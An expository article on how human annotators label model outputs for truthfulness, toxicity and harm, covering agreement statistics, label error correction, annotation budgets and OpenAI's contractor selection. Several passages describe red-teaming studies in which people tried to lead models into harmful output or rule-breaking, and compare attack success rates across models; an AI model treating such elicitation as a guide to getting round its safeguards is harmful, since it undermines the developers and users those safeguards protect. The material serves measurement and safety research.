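# The Reliability of Human Labels for Truthfulness, Toxicity and Red-Teaming Data

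## How people's judgements become scores for model outputs

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can check only a small share of the models' output automatically. Software can confirm that a sum is right or that a program runs, but it often takes a person to judge whether an answer is accurate, insulting or dangerous. Developers therefore pay people to read samples of output and record a judgement on each, then use these judgements to score models and train new ones.

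An annotator is a person who judges model outputs, and a label is the judgement they record. Some annotators are contractors whom a developer hires directly or through a vendor. Others are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks on an open platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. An automated judge (a classifier or another language model) can also label outputs in a person's place.

### From an answer to a score

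Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether antibiotics cure a cold, and the model replies: "No. Antibiotics do nothing against cold viruses, and only a moron would ask a doctor for them." The developer wants to know how often the model is offensive, and this reply is one of a thousand in the test.

Much of the outcome depends on choices made before anyone reads the reply. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had done or managed annotation. They divide the process into four stages: designing the task, managing annotators and collecting labels, assessing quality, and either improving the labels or settling the final ones. Published papers seldom record the decisions made within each stage. One interviewee had worked on labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Courtroom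 speech is full of interruptions, and the team had annotators label longer passages because it expected them to agree more. A remark that a lawyer made three times in one exchange then counted once, although repetition adds to such a remark's force. The antibiotics test involves a similar choice about whether annotators see only the reply or the user's question as well.

The developer also has to decide whom to hire, which all ten of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had found hard. Say it recruits five crowdworkers, gives them a short definition of toxic text and shows them the reply. Two label it toxic and three do not. The test needs one label per reply, so the developer takes the majority and records "not toxic" as the gold label, which everybody who later uses the data treats as correct. If 80 of the thousand replies have the gold label "toxic", the model's toxicity score is 8%. Nobody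 reading the score can tell that it would have been higher if one more of the five workers had labelled this reply toxic.

Majority vote is the most common way of combining labels, but not the only one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes teams that have annotators discuss each disagreement, teams that bring in one more person to break ties, and teams that treat disagreement as a sign of difficulty and remove the item. Removing these items makes the remaining labels look cleaner, but it also leaves the contested cases out of the test. A team can instead keep every label, but several of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had to produce a single label for items they believed were truly ambiguous, because the next step in their project required one.

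To label training data, annotators often compare two replies to the same question and pick the better one. A preference model (also called a reward model) learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would choose one reply over the other. If a civil version of the antibiotics reply scores 1.5 and the rude version 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks the civil version is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, so the annotators' choices also affect replies that no annotator reads. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT.

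### Truthfulness, toxicity and harm

A truthfulness label is a judgement of whether a statement is accurate, or of whether a given source supports it. These two judgements can differ, because a summary may faithfully repeat an error in the article it summarises. Neither judgement measures honesty. Ouyang and colleagues point out that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with what the model "believes". They had no way to infer that, so they measured whether the model's statements were true.

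A toxicity label is a judgement of whether text is rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise offensive, under whatever definition the annotator received. The antibiotics reply is true and, on most definitions, toxic. A reworded version, "What a sensible question! Yes, a short course of antibiotics will clear up a cold within two days," is false but would offend no one. An annotator who had to give each version a single quality score would have to weigh manners against accuracy, and nobody could tell from the score how much each had counted.

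A harm label is a judgement of whether an output could cause harm. It covers more than toxicity, since a polite output might lead someone to take a drug that cannot help them. Harm is also harder to judge than toxicity, because it depends on what happens after someone reads the output. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the text denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. Narrower questions require less guesswork from the annotator, but they leave out part of what people mean by harm.

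Even a carefully written harm criterion can combine two questions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) separate compliance, whether the model did what the request asked, from consequence, whether the output could hurt anyone. Their rule weighs the two by the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a reply that sets out steps counts as harmful even if the steps would fail. For fake news, the output must be able to cause some plausible harm, so an obviously absurd story does not count. The first author, who did all the labelling, found that applying the rule still depended a good deal on the annotator's knowledge. A harm label can therefore include a judgement of truthfulness that the annotator doesn't know enough to make. For example, someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about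 the history of an unfamiliar country.

### The attack and the verdict in red-teaming data

In red-teaming, people try to make a model behave badly. A red-teaming dataset contains their attempts, with labels for which ones succeeded. People both write the attacks and judge the results, and the same person may do both.

For the main data in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), collected at the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something harmful. After each turn they saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers used the choices to train a preference model for harmlessness, and the ratings as one measure of how easily each model could be led into harmful output. They did not define "harmful"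 because they considered it complex and subjective, so each attacker applied their own standard. For a sample of 1,000 attacks, three other annotators then read each transcript and rated the attack's success on the same scale. These annotators had only the transcript to go on, whereas the attackers knew what they had been trying to achieve and may have wanted to believe they had succeeded.

In a pilot evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored the judgements of red teamers and annotators separately (NIST, 2025). Red teamers tried to make applications break set rules, for example by getting them to reveal the ending of a television series, and then reported in a questionnaire how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Separate annotators labelled the dialogues. NIST turned each group's answers into a risk score out of 10. For a travel-planning application,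 the annotators' labels produced a score of 3.52 and the red teamers' answers 2.24. The annotators' score was also higher in the other two examples that NIST published. However, the red teamers' score included a question about how relevant the output was, so the gap does not measure only how far the two groups disagreed about whether attacks had worked.

Researchers usually reduce such judgements to an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the weakness of this number formally. Let *s* be the criterion the researcher cares about, which is 1 for an undesirable reply and 0 otherwise. Let *J* be the judge's verdict, also 1 or 0, which stands in for *s* whether the judge is a person or software. The success rate is the average of *J* over all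 attempts, but the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about *s*.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which another annotator, or the same annotator a month later, would give the same label. Validity is the degree to which the label measures what its users claim it measures. Labels can be highly reliable without being valid at all. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that defines undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". Annotators could apply that definition with perfect consistency, but their labels would have no bearing on safety.

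Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes into categories of violence and concentrated on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

Annotators can also agree because they share a mistake. Five people who all believe that antibiotics cure colds will label a reply that says so as true. The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly understood this, but many of them pursued high agreement anyway because outsiders would not trust the data without it. Statistics such as kappa and alpha measure reliability more accurately by correcting for chance agreement, but they do not measure validity.

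Checks of whether annotators agree with themselves are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, in which only 56 reported such a check. Yet it yields information that a comparison between people cannot, as a simple model shows. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write an observed label as a sum:

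*Y* = *μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*

Here *μ* is the item's true value, *β* is error from the item's difficulty, *ρ* is the annotator's stable tendency, and *σ* is a passing lapse from tiredness or distraction. They illustrate the terms with true-or-false claims. When asked twice whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures, an annotator with medical knowledge says "true" both times and another says "false" both times, so they differ in *ρ*. An annotator who first accepts and later rejects the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is shows *σ*. One round of labels from each person mixes *ρ* and *σ*, and a second round begins to separate them. Neither round exposes *β* when an item misleads everybody in the same direction, because detecting that error requires someone who knows the answer independently.

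The sum assumes that each item has one true value, *μ*. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks in which *μ* differs from person to person, so two annotators can disagree and both be right about their own view.

### Descriptive and prescriptive instructions

Whether a task has one right answer or many depends partly on its instructions. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own view, while under prescriptive instructions they apply a written rule regardless of their view. The distinction comes from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). For hate speech, the paper's descriptive question was "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and its prescriptive one was "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed criteria attached.

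A researcher who wants to know how opinions about offence vary needs descriptive labels and enough annotators to represent the population, which can mean dozens or hundreds for every item. A company that moderates a website needs prescriptive labels, because it wants a model that applies its content policy the same way every time. Röttger and colleagues regard neither kind as better, but they criticise datasets whose makers never chose between them, because those datasets neither capture the range of opinion nor encode a rule.

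Whether annotators apply a written rule or follow descriptive instructions and give their own opinions changes what a disagreement means. Under a written rule, two conflicting labels indicate that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and either problem needs fixing. Under descriptive instructions, the conflict may be a slip or the very difference of opinion the researcher was looking for, and the researcher can't tell which from the labels alone. A majority vote also defeats the purpose of descriptive data, because it discards the minority opinions the researcher wanted to collect.

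Written rules do not remove personal judgement. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which leaked in 2021, were about 300 pages long, but Röttger and colleagues hold that any guideline will have gaps, so annotators must sometimes use their own judgement. Kraus and Kroll warn against trying to define subjective concepts exhaustively, and cite the television study as an example of what can go wrong. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a detailed rule is a sound basis for a label that claims only "this text breaks our policy". The problem arises when someone presents that label as evidence of what the public finds violent or offensive.

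### Three sources of disagreement

Of the five crowdworkers who split over the word "moron", the three who labelled the reply "not toxic" might have had different reasons. One might have thought the task was to check the medical facts. Another might have read the definition, "insults a person or group", and been unsure whether people who ask for antibiotics are a group. The third might have understood the task and the definition but thought that bluntness about medicine isn't offensive.

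Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, call these cases operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. Operational failure, a mistake in doing the task, calls for better training and quality control. Policy ambiguity calls for a clearer rule in the instructions. Value pluralism, a real difference in values, calls for deliberation over whose view should count and how, because it is not an error that training could correct. Majority vote treats all three alike. In the invented example, the vote was three to two for "not toxic", and correcting the one plain mistake would reverse it.

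Real data contain similar mixtures. Oesterling and colleagues studied DICES, a set of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, each rated for safety by 123 annotators. The annotators' task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Some regularly marked a conversation unsafe when the user had been offensive and the chatbot had answered safely, so they seem to have misunderstood the task. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting an offensive remark, a case the safety policy did not clearly cover. The researchers did not ask the annotators for their reasons, but inferred them from patterns in the labels using simple statistical models of each annotator (annotator policy models).

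Misjudging the cause of low agreement harms annotators as well as the data. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who blamed low agreement on carelessness, rejected many annotators' work and declined to pay them. If the instructions were unclear, the next group would have disagreed just as much. Sometimes the item itself lacks necessary information that no instruction can supply. Harvey and colleagues suggest giving annotators an explicit option for such cases. NIST's pilot included an "unable to determine" option. Before a later calibration step, annotators chose it in 111 of their 741 answers on whether an application had broken its rules.

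Asking annotators to review their disagreements can explain many of them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed and categorized their own disagreements. They had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, usually because they had interpreted the comment differently and could see that the other reading was valid. People who explain their labels afterwards may give neater reasons than they had at the time, so these categories are informative but not conclusive.

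Mistakes are the easiest source of disagreement to isolate, since annotators often recognise one when they see it. Ambiguity and values are much harder to tell apart, partly because of how labels are recorded. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators normally record a label without noting which guideline they relied on, so the records don't show whether a person misread a rule or disliked it.

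A deeper obstacle is that clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, and anyone who makes it precise must decide whose idea of equality prevails. The researchers face the same difficulty in their own analysis of DICES. They classify annotators' objections to a model that changes the subject as ambiguity, but they classify a dispute over much the same behaviour as a difference in values. In that case, a model met a claim that the Earth is flat with friendly talk of Mount Everest. Millennial annotators found this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

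Experts disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of specialists who assessed the safety of AI responses on mental health, traces their disagreements to the professional frameworks and norms they worked from. If a developer wrote one of those frameworks into the instructions, agreement might well rise, but specialists who work from another framework would be applying a standard they reject.

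## How agreement is measured and how label errors change a score

Papers usually report disagreement between annotators as a single number, whatever caused it. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items that two annotators label alike:

*P*ₒ = items with matching labels ÷ all items

Suppose two annotators check the same 1,000 outputs for harm. Both flag the same 30, each flags 20 that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 930. They agree on 960 outputs, or 96%.

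Most of that agreement would arise even if neither of them read anything. Each annotator flags 50 outputs, which is 5%. If both picked their 50 at random, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the outputs and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this expected agreement, *P*ₑ:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

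Kappa is the agreement the annotators achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. If each annotator had flagged half of the outputs and they had still agreed on 96%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.92.

Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values above 0.80 "almost perfect". On that scale, agreement is moderate in one test and almost perfect in the other, although both have 40 disagreements in 1,000. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Kappa estimates are also imprecise when flags are rare. A simple approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.58 at about 0.45 to 0.71. James (2026) recommends always reporting such intervals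 in *Counting on Consensus*.

### Fleiss's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. Fleiss's kappa extends it to larger groups by counting the pairs of annotators who agree on each item. The five crowdworkers who split two to three over the word "moron" form ten pairs. One pair agrees on "toxic" and three agree on "not toxic", so agreement on that reply is 4/10. Fleiss's kappa averages this figure over all items and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. It requires the same number of labels for every item.

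Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement, so it suits crowdsourced data in which each person labels only some of the items. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. In the example these are 0.04 and about 0.095, so alpha is also 0.58. For two annotators who label everything, alpha and Cohen's kappa match closely only if both annotators flag about equally often, because alpha pools their labels to estimate chance agreement and Cohen's kappa keeps them separate. James's description of the two measures as equivalent in this case is therefore too broad. Alpha can also weight disagreements by how far apart the ratings are. On a five-point harm scale with squared distances, ratings of 1 and 5 count as sixteen times the disagreement of ratings of 1 and 2.

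Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the formula in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reduces to *P*ₑ = 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average share of items that annotators flag. This never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as flags become rarer. In the example it is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.96. With evenly split labels, AC1 and kappa are both 0.92. If harmful outputs become as rare as in the example and raw agreement stays at 96%, kappa falls to 0.58 while AC1 rises to about 0.96.

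*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether kappa is at fault when it is low for items that are nearly all alike. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the labels, as though annotators had assigned every one at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items vary so little. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, two annotators checked samples of results and judged most of them correct. In some samples one annotator gave every item the same label, and kappa was zero. This follows from the formula, because if one annotator always answers "correct" and the other does so 95% of the time, observed and expected agreement are both 95%, which leaves no agreement beyond chance.

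The low kappa in the worked example reflects a real problem with the harm labels. Of the 70 outputs that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only 30 (43%). AC1 is high because the two agree about the 930 outputs that neither flagged. A developer who wants to know whether annotators can find the harmful outputs learns more from the four counts (30, 20, 20 and 930) than from either coefficient. A low kappa also does not justify switching to AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that the switch changes the model of chance and does not repair the old estimate, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that Landis and Koch's labels do not apply to AC1.

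### From agreement to accuracy

Developers care about agreement largely because it may indicate how often annotators are right. When OpenAI's contractors compared outputs for InstructGPT, they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has two options, that one of them is correct, that each contractor picks it with the same probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. Two contractors then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

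*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.726

*p* = ½ (1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1)) ≈ 0.84

Each contractor would be right about 84% of the time, which is higher than the raw agreement rate. In nearly 3% of comparisons, both would be wrong but still count as agreeing.

The equation has a second solution, 0.16, in which the contractors are usually wrong but agree as often as in the first. Agreement alone cannot rule this out. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), which estimates correct labels from annotators' ratings, adds a constraint to its statistical model to exclude such annotators.

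The 84% figure rests on assumptions that simplify the calculation but are not very realistic. If one contractor is right 95% of the time and the other only 75%, they still reach the same 72.6% agreement. If contractors may also answer "equally good", two of them can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula no longer holds.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because some items are harder than others. If contractors are always right on 45.2% of comparisons and guess at random on the rest, they agree on all of the easy items and half of the hard ones. Their agreement is again 72.6%, but their accuracy is now 72.6% too. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* gives each item its own difficulty, whereas the standard model from Dawid and Skene (1979) describes only the annotators. Items that mislead everyone raise agreement and lower accuracy. Where a comparison is a matter of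 taste, there may be no correct option, and 72.6% then measures only how similar the contractors' preferences are.

### How errors move a score

Even quite accurate annotators can distort a score badly when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are truly harmful, and an annotator catches 80% of those but also flags 3% of the harmless ones. In a test of 10,000 outputs:

- 500 outputs are harmful, and the annotator flags 400 of them.
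- 9,500 are harmless, and the annotator flags 285 of them.

The measured rate is 685 in 10,000, or 6.85%, which is more than a third higher than the true rate. This annotator labels 96% of outputs correctly, but about four in ten of their flags are false alarms.

The same label errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A safer model with a true rate of 1% would score about 3.8%, so a fivefold difference in harmful outputs would look less than twofold. A model that never produced anything harmful would still score 3%.

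Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion. Let *t* be the true rate, *m* the measured rate, *a* the share of harmful outputs that the annotator catches and *f* the share of harmless outputs that the annotator wrongly flags. Flags come from both groups:

*m* = *at* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Multiplying out gives *m* = *f* + (*a* − *f*)*t*. Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by (*a* − *f*) gives the correction:

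*t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*) = (0.0685 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.05

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way and notes that it fails when *a* equals *f*, because a test that flags the sick and the healthy equally often carries no information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to automated judges, and it works just as well for human annotators.

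*a* and *f* are hard to estimate. A developer has to use a calibration set, a sample of outputs whose true labels it already knows. If that sample has 200 harmless outputs, an annotator whose real false-alarm rate is 3% would wrongly flag about six, but ten would not be surprising. Ten would give an estimate of 5%, and using 5% instead of 3% in the formula lowers the corrected rate from 5% to 2.5%. An estimate of 7% would make the corrected rate negative.

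A larger sample reduces this kind of error, but it does not help if the calibration outputs differ from the test outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a mismatch does more harm as the gap between *a* and *f* shrinks, and warns against using one set of error rates to compare several models. An annotator may, for instance, raise more false alarms on a model that discusses dangerous topics at length than on one that politely declines. For harm and toxicity, the "known" labels in the calibration set are themselves somebody's judgements, and no formula removes this circularity.

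### What a majority vote corrects

Developers more often try to reduce errors by hiring several annotators and taking the majority. With three independent annotators of the kind just described, at least two catch a harmful output with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

and at least two wrongly flag a harmless one with probability

0.03³ + 3 × 0.03² × 0.97 ≈ 0.0026

The measured rate becomes 0.05 × 0.896 + 0.95 × 0.0026, or about 4.7%. Voting removes nearly all of the false alarms but a smaller share of the misses, so the measured rate falls from well above the true 5% to slightly below it.

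All of this depends on the three annotators making different mistakes. If they all make the same ones, the majority repeats them and the score stays at 6.85%. If they share only some mistakes, the score can be less accurate than a single annotator's. Suppose the false alarms all come from 5% of the harmless outputs, perhaps passages of crime fiction, and each annotator has a 60% chance of flagging any one of these. Each annotator's overall false-alarm rate is still 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. But at least two of the three flag such a passage 64.8% of the time, so the majority's false-alarm rate is 3.24%, higher than any single annotator's. If the annotators still catch harmful outputs independently, the measured rate rises to about 7.6%.

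A majority vote amplifies whatever most annotators tend to think about an item, which helps when most of them tend to be right. If most annotators mislabel crime fiction, adding a fourth and fifth person with the same background and instructions would only make the mistaken labels more consistent.

### Agreement in toxicity and red-teaming data

Published toxicity datasets usually report moderate agreement. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) describes TRuST, a collection of social media posts and machine-written text. Its annotators were six hired students from different ethnic backgrounds, trained in three rounds, and their alpha for toxicity was 0.56. The paper also lists alphas for three earlier datasets: 0.46 for HateXplain, 0.51 for Social Bias Frames and 0.64 for ToxiGen. The datasets differ in material and in how they define toxicity, so the ranking means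 little, but none of the values is close to 0.8.

About 48% of TRuST's hand-labelled examples are toxic, so rarity does not explain its alpha of 0.56. With labels so evenly split, that alpha corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 78%. The two annotators in the worked example had almost the same coefficient, 0.58, but agreed on 96% of labels. A reader who saw only the coefficients would think the two sets of labels were about equally good, although TRuST's students disagreed more than five times as often.

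Harm labels in a red-teaming study produced a much higher figure. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, sent 726 attack prompts, half of them with images, to four models. Seventeen annotators then rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Alpha was 0.80 over all the replies, but it varied widely between models:

| Model | Attack success rate | Alpha |
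|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.82 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.79 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.69 |

Claude produced the fewest harmful replies, and annotators agreed least about its replies. Low agreement is expected when harmful replies are rare, because chance disagreement is then small and a few conflicting ratings lower alpha. This explanation is hard to square with GPT-4o's results, though. Its attack success rate was not much higher than Claude's, yet annotators agreed about it more than about any other model.

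The earlier example gives a rough estimate of how much rarity could contribute. Its annotators catch 80% of harmful outputs, wrongly flag 3% of harmless ones and err independently. Their kappa would be 0.63 if 19% of the outputs were harmful and 0.57 if 11% were. The observed gap between GPT-4o and Claude is nearly five times this difference, which suggests that rarity accounts for part of the gap but not most of it. The estimate is only a guide because it uses two labels, while the study used a five-point scale.

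Van Doren and Ford offer another explanation. Claude often refused outright, and annotators marked refusals separately from harmless replies that engaged with the prompt. More than half of the disagreements about Claude were over which of these two categories a reply belonged in, so the annotators mostly agreed that Claude had done no harm. With Pixtral, many disagreements were about how severe the harm was. The refusal explanation works only if Van Doren and Ford treated refusals as a separate level when they calculated alpha, and they describe that coding only for their charts of disagreements. If they scored refusals as 1, the same as harmless replies, confusing the two categories could not have lowered alpha. Merging the categories, recalculating alpha for each model and reporting raw agreement beside it would show whether the explanation is right.

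The overall alpha of 0.80 is higher than the alpha for three of the four models and well above their average of 0.71. Pooling the models mixes many clearly harmful replies from Pixtral with many clearly harmless ones from Claude. This raises the disagreement expected by chance, which raises alpha even though the annotators were no more consistent.

### More outputs or more annotators

Because labels cost money, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling many outputs a few times and labelling fewer outputs many times. With *N* outputs and *K* annotators per output, the budget is *N* × *K* labels. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google have studied this choice in simulations.

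The simulations compare two artificial models. Model A's answers have the same spread as the human labels, so if 70% of people call a comment toxic, A labels it toxic 70% of the time. Model B is A with random noise added, which makes it worse by design. The researchers repeatedly simulate human labels and model answers to find the smallest budget at which a significance test detects that A is better. The test requires a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

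Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found in *Forest vs Tree* that the best split between items and labels per item depends on the scoring method. If the score is accuracy against the majority label, a developer should label as many items as possible. With 30% noise in model B, 2,500 comments with one label each were enough for Toxicity, a large set of social media comments from Stanford, and 1,000 conversations with one label each were enough for data like DICES. If the score compares the whole spread of a model's answers with that of human answers, many annotators per item work better. The smallest sufficient budget for Toxicity was then 1,000 labels, with 120 per comment.

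That last result has limited practical use because a thousand labels at 120 per comment cover only eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because the noise makes model B worse by a similar amount on every comment, so almost any comment reveals the difference. A real model may handle insults well and fail on coded slurs, and a test with eight comments could easily contain no slurs. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and didn't check their results by collecting new labels. The best number of labels per comment also depends on the statistic. For the same score on the same dataset, the confidence interval was narrowest with five labels per comment, not 120.

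In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, an earlier simulation with numerical ratings, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) concluded that even 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings each when the score was the average distance from the mean human rating. When the score was instead the number of items on which each model came closer to the human rating, extra items helped more than extra ratings. Evidence from real ratings also favours extra items, at least for small panels. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. That analysis had only three ratings per item, so it could not test panels of 25 or 100 and conflicts less with the simulations than it first appears to.

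All these simulations treated the labels on one item as unrelated to the labels on the next. In practice, one person labels many items and brings the same habits to each. The team later addressed this weakness.

Differences in how strict labellers are can nearly double a score's margin of error. Suppose ten people each label 100 different outputs and flag 10% on average, but their personal flagging rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A formula that treats the 1,000 labels as independent gives a margin of error of about ±1.9 points, which is too narrow because each person's labels share that person's strictness. A formula that accounts for these differences gives about ±3.6. With the same ten people, even an unlimited number of outputs would only reduce the margin to about ±3.1, so narrowing it further would require more labellers.

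Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect by resampling real labels in three ways:

- **Whole annotators.** The simulator draws items and people at random, and each person it draws brings their own labels for all the chosen items. This requires data like DICES, in which everyone rated everything.
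- **Labels within each item.** The simulator draws items and then, for each one separately, draws from the people who labelled it. A strict annotator's labels on different items are no longer linked, so this scheme ignores who labelled what.
- **Batches.** The simulator draws batches of items that the same people labelled, then items and people within each batch. This fits the Toxicity dataset, in which the same annotators labelled 20 comments at a time.

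The table compares the smallest budgets that were enough to detect the worse model. "Distance" is the average gap between the model's label distribution and the annotators'.

| Dataset and score | Noise in model B | Budget, ignoring who labelled what | Budget, keeping each person's labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | not reached at 50,000 |
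| DICES, distance | 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES, distance | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, distance | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, distance | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Keeping identities in the simulator, rather than ignoring them, weakened the evidence even where the budget did not change. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for accuracy on DICES with 30% noise rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The best number of annotators per item for the distance score also rose, from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity.

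These budgets are rough guides. The Toxicity dataset has only five annotators per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats those five people's labels and can't show how 15 other people would have labeled the comment. Pandita and colleagues call this oversampling a poor substitute for a large annotation effort. They also had few datasets to choose from, because most public ones omit the identifiers that link a person's labels across items.

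The results nonetheless qualify some earlier advice. Korn and Welty (2026) wrote in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of *Forest vs Tree* for Google's research blog, that three to five annotators per item are often too few and that around 1,000 labels can be enough if developers split them well. In the newer simulations, 1,000 labels are still enough for some scores when the worse model is much worse, but majority-vote accuracy on DICES needed 5,000 labels at 30% noise under both schemes. Ignoring identities did not change that number, so the increase from the 1,000 in *Forest vs Tree* must have another cause. The likely cause is that the newer simulator resamples people's actual labels, while the older one drew from a smooth distribution fitted to them.

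## What developers and contractors report about the labelling work

Developers, labelling vendors and workers know things that can't be determined from the labels alone: who the annotators were, which rules they followed, how long they had and whether they did the work themselves. They publish only some of this information. OpenAI gave an unusually full account in 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues described how they hired and instructed the people whose labels it used to train InstructGPT.

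### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The researchers wanted people who would spot harmful outputs and who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They assessed candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because it was toxic, sexual or political. The researchers compared these flags with their own.
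- Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- Candidates wrote replies to prompts that needed delicate handling, and the researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7.
- Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally select contractors by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team with broad knowledge.

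The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking and an average grade of 6 for the written replies. They made the final choice by judgement because the fourth criterion had no objective score.

The first two tests score candidates on their agreement with OpenAI's staff. They screen out careless candidates, but also careful ones who have a different idea of what is offensive, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Such tests suit prescriptive labels better than descriptive ones. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to their contractors' preferences and their own.

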